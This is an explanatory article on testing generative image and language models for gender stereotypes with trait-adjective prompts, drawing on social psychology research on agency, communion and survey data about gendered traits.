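# Personality-trait adjectives as prompts for testing gender stereotypes in generative AI

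## How an adjective in a prompt can reveal a gender association

A trait prompt, such as "a photo of a decisive person", asks a generative AI system for a person described only by a trait adjective, a word for a lasting personal quality like "decisive" or "kind". The prompt does not specify gender, but the person in the picture almost always looks like a woman or a man. To test for gender stereotypes, researchers send the same trait prompt many times, count the women and the men, and compare the result with what they get without the adjective. Most of the adjectives come from social psychology, particularly work on the Big Two, the finding that people judge one another mainly on agency (getting ahead) and communion (getting along).

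Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, ran a test of this kind on three image generators: DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion SDXL. They generated 192 pictures, 64 from each system, with the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person", and another 192 with "color portrait photograph of a competent person". They made half the pictures in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, in case the systems' output fluctuated temporarily. They recorded perceived gender, which is the gender that a human rater, or in other studies a classifier program, assigns to a generated person. One author classified every picture as a woman or a man, and a second author independently classified a fifth of them and agreed each time. The prompt without an adjective produced 141 pictures of women, and the prompt with "competent"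 produced 45.

In the notation of probability, the test compares two quantities:

P(woman | "competent person") and P(woman | "person")

The vertical bar means "given". The first quantity is the probability that a picture shows a woman, given the prompt with the adjective. It is about 23% here, based on 45 women in 192 pictures. The second is the default share, here about 73%. The shift is the difference between them, a fall of 50 percentage points.

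The comparison has to include the default share because it is rarely near one half and varies widely. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 pictures per prompt with each of two commercial systems. For "a person", women made up 36.2% of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 99.0% of those from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Small changes in wording can also shift the share. GPT Image 1.5 produced 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". A tester who compared "someone kind" with "a human being" could therefore record a large shift even if "kind" had no effect, so the two prompts should differ only in the adjective. If 99% of the default pictures already show women, an adjective can raise the share by at most one percentage point, so a link between a trait and women cannot show up as a shift.

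### Why the system has to supply a gender

A description is underspecified when it leaves out something that the result must contain, as every short description of a scene does. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet", which specifies neither the food nor the animal. Gender is a special case because English grammar lets a writer mention a boss addressing workers without indicating the boss's gender, while a photograph of the boss's face leaves much less room for that. The paper argues that when the prompt gives no guidance, a model is likely to revert to correlations in its training data, and the boss may well come out male.

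Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways a system could handle this. It could keep the picture as vague as the text, for instance by drawing a stick figure or turning the person away from the viewer, or it could produce a set of pictures diverse enough to cover the range of people the words might mean. Systems seldom produce vague pictures in practice. For *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) generated portraits with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in October 2022. At least one of their three annotators found no gender cue in 6% of the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion pictures, and in none of those from DALL-E 2. Their prompts asked for a "portrait" in order to get a visible face, which made vague pictures unlikely.

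A single picture provides almost no evidence about diversity across a set, because a system that produced women and men equally often for "competent person" would still show a man half the time. Only the proportion of women and men over many pictures can reveal an association.

### How a prompt becomes one sample

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate and remove the noise, using the caption as a clue to the original picture. To make a new picture, the program turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, starts from pure noise, and removes the noise in steps. The numbers from the prompt influence each step, and the noise gradually becomes a face that a viewer will read as female or male. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, and different starting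 noise gives a different face.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one word in a single pair of pictures by holding the seed constant. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) gave the model MultiFusion the same seed and sentence structure with the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor". The two pictures were nearly identical except for the perceived gender. Such a pair shows that a word can change the perceived gender. Measuring how often it does so requires many seeds, and tests of trait prompts normally let the seed vary.

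A language model instead generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a request for a short story about a competent person, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Gender usually enters at the first name or pronoun. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 55% and "she" 45% at that point. Over many stories, the heroes will divide in roughly that proportion, and within each story the later pronouns will mostly match the first because each new token depends on the text so far. A story can avoid gender more easily than a portrait can, by using "they" throughout or no pronoun at all, so a tester has to decide what to do with neutral answers.

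The count also depends on temperature, a setting most language models have that controls how closely the random draw follows the calculated probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so a 55 to 45 lean toward "he" produces "he" in every story. A share of 100% men can therefore come from a strong association or from a weak one at temperature zero.

In both kinds of system, each output is one draw from a probability distribution that the network has learned. Strictly speaking, though, the tester samples from the distribution of the whole product. Fraser and colleagues mention that OpenAI had extended DALL-E 2 to diversify its output when a prompt describes a person without further detail, so a count of that system's outputs reflects both the model and this correction.

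A share measured from more pictures is more reliable. If the true share is about 73%, the 95% margin of error is about six points in either direction for 192 pictures and about 18 points for 24, the number that Fraser and colleagues generated per system for their bare prompt. A shift of 50 points is well outside the margin at either sample size, but a shift of ten points could easily be due to chance in the smaller sample.

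### From groups to traits, and back

The counts matter because they are connected to what people believe about women and men. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?* defines gender stereotypes as shared beliefs, accurate or not, about the attributes, personality traits and abilities of women and men. Psychologists distinguish descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what a group is like ("women are warm"), from prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what it should be like ("women ought to be warm"). *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls* adds proscriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how a gender should *not* behave.

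A woman who is forceful at work surprises people who believe women aren't forceful (a descriptive stereotype), but people who believe women shouldn't be forceful (a prescriptive one) have a reason to punish her. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, review research on this backlash, including evidence of bias against assertive women in hiring. They also report that descriptive stereotypes have shifted as more women have taken on leadership roles, while beliefs about how women and men should be have stayed largely traditional.

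An adjective alone does not distinguish descriptive stereotypes from prescriptive ones. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* used one list of about twenty characteristics for both, with "communal" standing for nurturing, warm, sensitive and gentle, but asked a different question about the list for each. A trait prompt includes no such question. If "a warm person" mostly yields women, the images the model learned from may reflect how photographers and caption writers think women are, or how they like women to appear. The descriptive reading is more natural, but the count of women does not establish it.

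Psychologists have measured stereotypes with lists of adjectives since 1933, when Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave students at Princeton University a checklist of 84 adjectives. The students marked the words that seemed typical of each of several ethnic and national groups. The most frequently marked words made up each group's stereotype, and how much the students agreed indicated how widely they shared it. Later researchers repeated the study at Princeton to see how the stereotypes had changed. The list was a persistent weakness of the method. Otterbacher and colleagues recount that one group of critics found the original list out of date and added 300 attributes, which made the task considerably harder for the participants.

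A trait prompt reverses the method of Katz and Braly, who started from a group and collected traits. It starts from a trait and records which group appears. Otterbacher and colleagues applied this reversal to image search by sending Bing the query "person" and then 68 queries such as "intelligent person". Fraser and colleagues did the same with image generators. They note that most psychological studies start with women and ask which traits are associated with them, whereas they ask for an emotional person and see whether a woman appears.

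The two directions can give different answers even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a hypothetical collection of captioned portraits might contain 300 of women and 700 of men, with the word "kind" in some captions and "doting" in a few.

| Portraits | Women | Men | P(word \| woman) | P(woman \| word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 | 700 | – | 30% (default share) |
| "Kind" in the caption | 60 | 70 | 20% | 46% |
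| "Doting" in the caption | 9 | 1 | 3% | 90% |

In this collection, 20% of women have "kind" in their captions, compared with 10% of men. Most of the people described as "kind" are still men, because the collection has many more men overall. A random sample of pictures from the "kind" row would therefore suggest a slight male association when compared with an even split, but a clear female association when compared with the default share of 30% women. Nine of the ten people described as "doting" are women, but a checklist about women would probably miss the word because it appears in hardly any of their captions.

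Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects the columns:

P(woman | kind) / P(man | kind) = [P(kind | woman) / P(kind | man)] × [P(woman) / P(man)]

With the numbers from the table, 60/70 equals 2 × 300/700. The factor of 2 is the association between the word and gender, and 300/700 is the imbalance of the collection as a whole. Comparing a trait prompt with the bare prompt is meant to remove that imbalance and leave the association. For a real generator this works only approximately, because a model does not reproduce its training captions in exact proportion and the caption "person" has associations of its own, as the gap Balestri found between "someone" and "a human being" shows.

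Psychologists had considered the direction of stereotypes before these generators existed. *Stereotypes Possess Heterogeneous Directionality* criticises earlier studies for giving people a group label and asking for attributes, since this favours beliefs that run from group to attribute. To find other beliefs, the researchers asked undergraduates questions such as how they could tell that a man was gay without asking him. A trait prompt is closer to that question than to a request for a group's attributes. A generator's results can therefore disagree with a trait survey simply because the generator test measures the probability of a gender given a trait, while the survey measures the probability of a trait given a gender.

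### Why traits as well as occupations

Occupations were the obvious place to start testing image generators, because governments publish the share of women in each job. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used prompts about both occupations and personality traits. For occupations, they compared pictures from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022. The share of women in the pictures correlated strongly with the share in the workforce, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. However, it came within five percentage points of the official figure for only eight of 43 occupations with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion.

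A developer can use the first of these results as a partial defence. If most roofers are men, pictures that mostly show male roofers match the workforce, and only the excess needs another explanation. The official share gives both sides a figure to debate, but Naik and Nushi do not treat it as a standard of fairness. A model that matched it would avoid worsening an existing imbalance but would not correct it, and the figures cover only the United States.

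Nobody can excuse a skew in pictures of "a kind person" as a copy of the workforce, because no labour statistic gives the share of kind people who are women. Otterbacher and colleagues chose traits to study general stereotypes instead of beliefs about one profession at a time. Trait adjectives are also easier to translate than occupations. Friedrich and colleagues needed several sets of translations for their 150 occupations, because German, for example, makes the translator pick a masculine or feminine noun for "doctor". They needed only one set for their 20 adjectives, since the word for "person" can refer to anyone even where its grammatical gender is feminine.

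A drawback of trait adjectives is that they are harder to depict than occupations. An occupation suggests tools or a uniform, but it is hard to say what a sincere person looks like. For some trait prompts in Naik and Nushi's study, more than half of Stable Diffusion's images contained no people, and the researchers dropped the model from that part of the work.

The absence of official figures also leaves researchers without an outside check. Personality questionnaires come closest, but they give scores on a scale, and someone would still have to decide what score counts as kind. Friedrich and colleagues compare every prompt with an even gender split, which they call a normative choice made irrespective of demographic facts. For "person", that choice matches the population, which is about half female. For "kind person", it depends on a view about what pictures ought to look like, and someone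 who rejects that view can reasonably reject the score. Measuring the shift from the default share of women does not require such a view, but it can show only that the adjective changed the proportion of women, not what the proportion should have been.

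## Agency and communion: the theory behind the Big Two

The American psychologist David Bakan introduced agency and communion as a pair in *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966), where he described them as two ways in which any living thing exists. Agency is its existence as an individual, which shows in self-protection, self-assertion and the urge to master its surroundings. Communion is its participation in something larger, such as a family or a community, which shows in contact, openness and cooperation. Bakan thought that people need both, and he worried about "unmitigated" agency, the pursuit of one's own ends without regard for anyone else. He also associated agency more with men and communion more with women.

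Later psychologists turned this account of how people live into one of how they judge each other. From 1983 onward, Guido Peeters distinguished traits by who benefits from them. Confidence and intelligence mainly help the person who has them, while tolerance and trustworthiness mainly help the people around them. *Agency and communion from the perspective of self versus others* (Abele and Wojciszke, 2007) made this the main difference between agency and communion. By this definition, which does not refer to gender, "decisive" is agentic because decisiveness helps the decisive person reach a goal. If an image generator mostly produces men for "a decisive person", that is therefore a finding about the generator, not a consequence of what "agentic" means.

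### How ratings of many traits reduce to two dimensions

Suppose people rate their acquaintances on "friendly", "kind", "clever" and "efficient". The acquaintances who get high ratings for "friendly" will probably get high ratings for "kind" too, and "clever" will tend to go with "efficient". Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores that could produce such correlations. With two factors, the model is:

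rating of person *i* on trait *j* = *a*ⱼ × *F*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ × *G*ᵢ + remainder

*F* and *G* are the person's scores on the two factors. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, measure how strongly the trait is connected to each factor. "Friendly" and "kind" might have high loadings on *F* and low ones on *G*, in which case a researcher would call *F* communion. The share of variance explained is the fraction of the variation in ratings that the two factors account for.

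Multidimensional scaling, a related method, turns judgements of similarity into a map. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan asked people to group trait words that went together in people they knew, then placed words close together if they were often grouped together. One direction on the map ran from socially bad to socially good traits, and another from intellectually bad to intellectually good ones. Psychologists have also described the two dimensions as good-bad and hard-soft. Both descriptions can be right, because rotating the map doesn't change the distances between words. The evidence for two dimensions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pair of names.

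The good-bad description matters for trait prompts because "warm" and "competent" are both compliments. A generator that linked women to favourable words in general would produce more women for both, and a tester who used only "warm" might mistake this for a link between women and communion. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing agentic and communal words of similar valence (how favourable or unfavourable a word is).

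Wojciszke's laboratory in Poland reported in the late 1990s that warmth and competence accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. A figure like this depends heavily on what the researchers asked. If every rating scale in a study is about either kindness or ability, two factors will explain most of the variance even if people care about many other qualities.

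### Warmth and competence in the stereotype content model

The stereotype content model applies the two dimensions to groups. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, start from the idea that people who have to deal with a group want to know whether it means them well and whether it can act on its intentions. They call the first warmth and the second competence, which correspond roughly to communion and agency.

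Fiske and colleagues argued that many stereotypes are mixed, and that the favourable part helps to maintain the group's position in society. Social psychologists had previously treated prejudice mostly as uniform dislike. In Fiske and colleagues' account, people see the elderly as warm but incompetent and pity them, and see the rich as competent but cold and envy them. People feel contempt for groups that seem to lack both qualities, such as welfare recipients, and admire their own group and its allies, which they see as both warm and competent.

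In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults, recruited in Massachusetts, rated 23 groups on a five-point scale. The researchers asked how American society viewed each group and told the raters that their own beliefs were not of interest. The competence scale consisted of "competent", "confident", "independent", "competitive" and "intelligent", and the warmth scale of "tolerant", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere". The researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each group and kept the items that consistently loaded together across groups.

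The groups included several kinds of women. Students rated housewives about 1.5 points higher on warmth than on competence, but they rated businesswomen 0.9 points and feminists 1.0 points higher on competence than on warmth. A stereotype of "women" in general may therefore hide different stereotypes of particular groups of women.

According to the model, a group's high status leads people to see it as competent, and competition with the group leads them to see it as cold. The status questions covered a group's jobs, economic success and education. The competition questions included whether resources that go to the group are likely to take resources away from "people like me". The table shows the correlations across the 23 groups' average ratings, then the correlations within each rater's answers, averaged over raters.

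| Correlation | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Status with competence, group averages | .98 | .97 |
| Status with competence, individual raters | .83 | .64 |
| Competition with warmth, group averages | −.68 | −.53 |
| Competition with warmth, individual raters | −.22 | −.11 |

The link between status and competence is much better supported than the link between competition and coldness, which nearly disappears when each rater's scores are analyzed separately. The correlation between status and competence is .98, high enough to suggest that the two scales measure the same thing. Fiske and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that having a prestigious job is conceptually different from being able, and that averaging over many raters inflates the correlation. Both points are right, but the correlation still can't show that status causes the impression of competence, because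 the same people rated both at the same time.

If the causal claim is true, it affects the choice between traits and occupations as test prompts. Fiske and colleagues compare their model to social role theory, the psychologist Alice Eagly's proposal that people infer women's and men's traits from the roles they see each group in. On either account, people who see mostly men in high-status jobs will come to think of men as more competent. A generator could pick up an association in a similar way if pictures with "competent" or "confident" in their captions often show executives. Any gender skew in images of "a competent person" might then come partly from occupations, even though the prompt mentions none.

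The nine adjectives come from a pool of traits that Fiske and colleagues took from a 1996 study of communality and agency in gender stereotypes. They dropped the unfavourable words because their respondents did not apply them consistently across groups. The scales therefore measure how far society credits a group with good qualities. Because the adjectives come from research on gender, it would be circular to cite a gender difference on them as evidence that the Big Two happen to coincide with gender.

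*Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's findings generalise to about 50 countries, though the relation between warmth and competence varies. The two are mostly unrelated in very unequal societies, where many groups have mixed stereotypes. In the most equal and peaceful societies, groups that seem warm usually seem competent too, since nearly everyone counts as part of the in-group. Warmth and competence also go together in countries with severe internal conflict, which divide sharply into "us" and "them".

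### Judging others and judging oneself

Abele and Wojciszke's dual perspective model, which they set out in 2007 and reviewed in 2014, starts from the question of who benefits from a trait. A colleague's dishonesty harms the people who deal with them, so observers have good reason to look for communion first. People pursuing a goal need to know whether they have the ability and drive to reach it, so agency matters more when they judge themselves.

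Several kinds of evidence support the model's claim about observers. People recognise communal words faster than agentic ones in lexical-decision tasks, where they decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They are also faster to classify communal words as positive or negative. When they form an impression of a stranger, they look for communal information first and spend longer studying it. For self-judgement, Wojciszke and Bialobrzeska state that people's ratings of their own agency predict their self-esteem better than ratings of their own communion do, independently of culture. They also note that people describe their own behaviour, and that of people close to them, in more agentic terms than the behaviour of others.

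The rule has exceptions that fit its logic. People care more about another person's agency when their own outcomes depend on that person, as with a surgeon or a business partner. They also care a great deal about their own morality when they think about their reputation, because they are then looking at themselves as others would. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues use this change of perspective to explain why some studies find that morality outweighs competence even in how people see themselves.

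Trait prompts and most captions written by photographers and picture editors describe other people. They take the observer's perspective, in which communion normally matters more than agency. This suggests that results for descriptions of other people may not carry over to texts in which people describe themselves, such as cover letters, where agentic words serve a different purpose. The difference in perspective does not predict which gender a generator will produce for a given word.

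### The facets of agency and communion

In 2016, Abele and several colleagues divided agency and communion into two facets each. This let them describe people who are high on one facet and low on the other, such as a charming swindler or a brilliant engineer who is too timid to speak in a meeting.

| Dimension | Facet | Other name | Example words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Assertiveness | – | assertive, confident |
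| Agency | Competence | Ability | competent, efficient |
| Communion | Warmth | Friendliness | friendly, sociable |
| Communion | Morality | – | trustworthy, sincere |

They tested the division with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which traits belong together and then check how well the ratings fit. The four facets appeared in English, French, German, Polish and Chinese. Two of the names can cause confusion, because "warmth" and "competence" are dimensions in the stereotype content model but only facets here.

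The facets of one dimension can have different effects. According to a research summary by Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, within agency, self-esteem is more closely related to assertiveness than to competence, while the reverse is true of a favourable opinion of someone else. Within communion, people's opinion of others depends more on morality than on warmth. People also fear more for their reputation when someone attacks their morality than when someone attacks their friendliness.

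The division of agency into assertiveness and ability is especially important for tests of gender stereotypes. "Assertive" and "intelligent" are both agentic, but people may well link "assertive" to men and "intelligent" to neither gender. The competence scale of Fiske and colleagues mixes the two facets, since "competitive" and "independent" have more to do with assertiveness, and "intelligent" with ability. Suppose a generator produced 20% women for "competitive" and 50% for "intelligent", with a default share of 50%. The average of 35% would suggest that the model moderately links agency to men, which would be wrong for both words. Similarly, the fall of 50 percentage points that Weinmann and colleagues measured for "competent" concerns only one facet, and is not direct evidence about assertiveness or any communal trait.

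### How the ABC model lets dimensions emerge from similarity

Alex Koch and several colleagues objected that most tests of the stereotype content model could not have found any dimensions beyond the model's own. *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (Koch, 2016), a dissertation that includes this research, compares the problem to rating cars. If people rated cars only on maximum speed and number of airbags, every car would fit on a two-dimensional map, but the map would not show which qualities people actually use to compare cars. The choice of groups can also bias the result, because researchers who prompt people to think of race and gender will get groups that differ in race and gender.

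Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, therefore asked people how similar groups were, without saying in what respect. They ran seven studies with 4,451 participants. In the first, 213 people recruited online each named 40 social groups that came to mind, and the researchers kept the 80 that more than a tenth of them named. These included Democrats, nerds, parents, women and men. Another 843 people each rated 80 of the 3,160 possible pairs, chosen at random, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", which gave about 21 ratings per pair.

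Multidimensional scaling then gave each group a position, so that the distances between positions matched the average dissimilarity ratings as well as possible. On a two-dimensional map, the distance between groups *i* and *j* is the ordinary straight-line distance:

*d*ᵢⱼ = √[(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²]

A one-dimensional map retained 57% of the variance in the dissimilarity ratings, a two-dimensional map 73%, and a three-dimensional map 81%. A fourth dimension added only three percentage points. The next five studies varied the method and the groups, and included a German sample. In those studies, two dimensions retained 78% to 93% of the variance.

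To find out what the map's directions meant, the researchers had 620 more people rate the groups on 24 scales, such as "poor-wealthy" and "cold-warm", with each person using one scale. They then used regression to see which ratings rose steadily in some direction across the map. Ratings of agency (power, wealth, status and confidence) did, and so did ratings of beliefs, from conservative and religious to liberal and science-oriented. Communion was instead highest near the centre of the map, among groups that seemed average in both agency and beliefs, and lower toward the edges, where people placed managers, homeless people, punks and religious people.

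Abele, Ellemers and colleagues attribute this pattern to similarity between the rater and the group. People tend to see a group as trustworthy and likable if its agency and beliefs resemble their own. People who feel powerful rate powerful groups higher on communion, and progressive people do the same for progressive groups. Raters therefore agree less about communion than about agency or beliefs.

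The method only partly resolves Koch's own objection. People can base their similarity ratings on any quality they like, but the names of the dimensions still come from scales that the researchers chose. In later studies, Koch and colleagues tried to fix this by asking participants to label the directions themselves, and other raters confirmed that the labels contained nothing the 24 scales had missed.

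The researchers reduced the ABC model's 24 scales with principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. Three components explained 35%, 28% and 15% of the variance. The researchers dropped eight scales that did not belong clearly to one component, including "incompetent-competent", "unintelligent-smart" and "masculine-feminine". Agency in the model is therefore closer to social standing than to ability, and perceived masculinity does not belong clearly to any of the three components. Both findings limit what the model implies for trait prompts.

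Koch also distinguishes between deciding how to behave toward a member of a group and surveying the groups in a society, as an amateur sociologist might. The ABC studies examine the second task. Somebody who compares 80 groups at once has good reason to think about wealth and politics. A trait prompt involves only one person, and it is less clear that the same dimensions would dominate. Still, words from the ABC model such as "traditional" and "modern" may have gender associations, which a test built only on the Big Two would miss.

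### The integration of 2021

By 2020 social psychologists had at least five competing models of social judgement. Abele, Naomi Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Vincent Yzerbyt, who each had a stake in one of these models, wrote *Navigating the Social World* as an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals work together to settle what they can.

| Model | What people typically judge | Main dimensions |
|---|---|---|
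| Dual perspective model | Themselves or one or two other people | Agency, communion |
| Behavioral regulation model | One or two groups, often their own | Morality, sociability, competence |
| Dimensional compensation model | Two groups, compared with each other | Competence, warmth |
| Stereotype content model | 12 to 20 groups or individuals | Competence, warmth |
| ABC model | Up to 90 groups | Agency, beliefs, communion |

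The five authors proposed neutral names so that the terms would not favor any one model. The Vertical dimension covers agency and competence, since it is about rising in a hierarchy. The Horizontal dimension covers communion, warmth, sociability and morality, since it is about moving closer to other people or further away. Each has the two facets from the dual perspective model. Proponents of four of the models accepted this scheme, but supporters of the ABC model did not. They still argue that status belongs inside the Vertical dimension and that beliefs are a third dimension. The authors described experiments that could settle the disagreement, in which researchers would vary the number of targets and the purpose of the judgement and let people choose their own terms.

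They also found that which dimension comes first depends on what is measured. People recognize communion faster than agency, and it usually counts for more in their opinion of others. But differences in agency are easier to observe and more stable because people can judge them from titles, test results and possessions, so people agree about them more.

The relation between the dimensions also depends on the comparison. The dimensional compensation model describes what happens when people compare exactly two groups of unequal status: they tend to rate the higher-status group as more competent than warm and the lower-status group as more warm than competent. This compensation weakens if they think the difference in status is illegitimate or if the groups are in open conflict. A test that sorts every output into women and men also compares two groups. If a generator has learned from human descriptions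 that follow this pattern, a male skew for "competent" and a female skew for "warm" may be two effects of a single contrast, so a tester should hesitate to count them as independent evidence.

### Do people use more than two or three dimensions?

All of these models place people's judgements on a small number of scales. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) instead asked people to write down whatever characteristics came to mind about one social group at a time. Their four studies had 1,470 participants. They analysed the answers with dictionaries, which are lists of words on one topic. If somebody described a group as "smart and friendly", a program matched "smart" to the ability list and "friendly" to the sociability list.

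The answers included the familiar dimensions, but also much about health, appearance and deviance (how far a group departs from what is normal), which the earlier models leave out. The full taxonomy has about 14 dimensions. The free descriptions improved predictions of people's attitudes toward the groups compared with rating scales alone. Part of the improvement came from how often a dimension appeared, which average ratings don't show. For example, people might rate farmers and Christians as equally warm and competent, but mostly mention competence when they describe farmers and warmth when they describe Christians.

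Nicolas and colleagues extend the criticism to the ABC model, because a similarity map cannot show what share of people's stereotypes its dimensions cover. Researchers can measure that share by counting words. In earlier work with a small sample of groups, their dictionaries covered 84% of what participants wrote.

Defenders of the Big Two can answer that two broad dimensions can still be the best short summary, even though people have much more to say. Fiske, who helped create the stereotype content model, co-wrote both the criticism and the 2021 integration, and the integration already discusses early results from the free descriptions. Communion was consistently among the most frequent topics, but what people mentioned also depended on their purpose. They wanted to know about warmth when a new group was moving into their neighbourhood, and more about status and beliefs when they had to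 analyse the groups in their country. Caldera and Mosso (2026) take a similar position and use both models side by side. They note that the two broad dimensions can be enough for evaluating many targets, while judgements of a single target are more detailed.

The reply works better for trait adjectives than for stereotypes in general. Health and appearance are mostly not personality traits, so a trait prompt leaves them out by design, and the Big Two can organise most of the remaining words. Some still fit badly, such as "emotional", which is a familiar part of the stereotype of women but does not clearly help a person get ahead or get along. A test that uses only agentic and communal words can miss a strong association with a word like this and find no bias. Appearance can also return in the output, because a generator has to give a "warm person" a face, an age and clothes.

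### The Big Five and other pairs called the "Big Two"

The Big Two describe what people look for when they judge somebody, including strangers and whole groups about whom they may be wrong. They are easily mistaken for a shorter version of the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), which also came out of factor analyses of trait words. The Big Five, however, describe how people differ from one another, usually based on questionnaires that people answer about themselves or someone they know well. A finding that women score higher than men on agreeableness would therefore be about women and men, while a finding that people expect women to be warm is about the people who hold that expectation.

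The Big Five traits do not correspond neatly to agency and communion. Agreeableness is close to communion, but extraversion includes both assertiveness, which is agentic, and sociability, which is communal. A list of words for extraversion would therefore be a poor test of either dimension.

Some personality psychologists also use "Big Two" for two broader factors that they find above the Big Five. John Digman named them alpha and beta in 1997, and Colin DeYoung later called them stability and plasticity. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, while plasticity combines extraversion and openness. Gerard Saucier and colleagues compared trait words across languages and arrived at a similar pair, social self-regulation and dynamism. These pairs resemble communion and agency, but they can classify the same word differently. "Efficient", for example, describes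 conscientiousness and so falls under stability, along with agreeableness, but in social judgement it is an agentic word. A researcher who took "efficient" from a list of stability words and treated it as communal would be testing the wrong dimension.

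## What surveys say about which traits people link to women and men

Calling a generator's output stereotypical implies that many people link the trait in the prompt to the gender the generator produced. The definitions of agency and communion don't mention gender, so evidence for this link has to come from surveys, which pollsters and psychologists have run since the 1940s. Respondents widely agree that women are more communal, and agree somewhat less that men are more agentic. Most people now see no difference in competence between women and men.

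### The first lists of masculine and feminine words

Many gendered adjectives in later research come from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire that the American psychologist Sandra Bem published in 1974. Bem thought a person could be both masculine and feminine, and wanted to score the two separately. With several students, Bem collected about 200 characteristics that seemed desirable and either masculine or feminine in tone. A hundred Stanford undergraduates, half of them women, then rated how desirable each characteristic was in American society. Each student rated them only for a man or only for a woman. A characteristic qualified as masculine if both female and male students rated it significantly more desirable for a man, and as feminine if both rated it significantly more desirable for a woman. The final lists have 20 masculine items, such as "assertive" and "self-reliant", 20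 feminine ones, such as "compassionate" and "yielding", and 20 neutral ones.

Because Bem asked which traits were desirable, the inventory records the prescriptive stereotypes of one campus in the early 1970s. A tester who borrows "yielding" from it has evidence that those students thought society wanted women to yield, but not that people today think women do. *Behind Closed Doors* (Martin and Flynn, 2026) reviews research in which beliefs about how communal women are correlate only weakly, and often not at all, with beliefs about how communal they should be.

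Starting in 1972, John Williams and Deborah Best gave university students the 300 words of the Adjective Check List, a standard list for describing personality, and asked whether each word was more often associated with men, with women or with neither. The project eventually covered 30 countries, and the answers were broadly similar across them. Students said words like "adventurous" and "forceful" were more often associated with men, and words like "sentimental" and "submissive" with women. This is still some of the widest evidence for individual adjectives, but it comes from students and is about 50 years old.

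### Seventy years of American polls

*Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 16 nationally representative US polls. The polls covered 30,093 adults between 1946 and 2018. Fifteen came from archives, and the researchers commissioned the last one. A typical question asked whether a characteristic was more true of women or men, or equally true of both. Three of the researchers independently sorted the traits into 13 communal, 17 agentic and 10 competence traits. The facet scheme treats competence as part of agency, but the researchers separated the two because they expected them to show different trends.

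Their main measure leaves out everyone who answered "equal":

share choosing women = women / (women + men)

If 300 of 1,000 people say that "ambitious" is truer of women, 500 say men and 200 say both equally, the share choosing women is 300 of the 800 who chose a gender, or 37.5%. The researchers separately analysed the share who answered "equal", which is 20% in this example.

| Traits | Polls | Share choosing women, average | "Equal" answers, average | Trend in the share choosing women |
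|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communion | 12 | 85% | 24% | Rising |
| Agency | 9 | 32% | 33% | No significant change |
| Competence | 11 | 64% | 39% | Rising |
| Intelligence only | 8 | 66% | 59% | Rising |

For communion, the share choosing women rose from 54% in 1946 to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. Part of this increase may come from changes in the questions. The 1946 poll asked about handling people well, being polite and being unselfish, while the 2018 poll asked about being affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional. Eagly and colleagues list these changes as a limitation. The communion trend also stopped being statistically significant once they controlled for the switch from face-to-face interviews to telephone and then online polls. The polls are therefore much stronger evidence that people now link communion to women than of how much that belief has changed.

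Men kept their advantage in agency throughout. But in earlier research, Amanda Diekman and Eagly found that people believe women and men have become more alike in agency and will continue to.

Beliefs about competence changed most clearly. The share of respondents who said that women and men were equally competent rose from 25% in 1946 to 70% in 2018. Among those who still saw a difference, opinion moved from favouring men to favouring women. Intelligence is the best single item to follow because pollsters asked about it so often. Of the people who said one sex was more intelligent, 34% chose women in 1946 and 65% did in 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *The more competent sex* (2019), 86% of the 2018 respondents said that the sexes were equally intelligent, 9% chose women, and 5% chose men.

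A model that draws mostly men for "a competent person", as the three generators tested by Weinmann and colleagues did, doesn't match current American opinion. The skew may still be harmful, and it may resemble what people believed in 1946, but testers can't explain it as a reflection of what most people think today.

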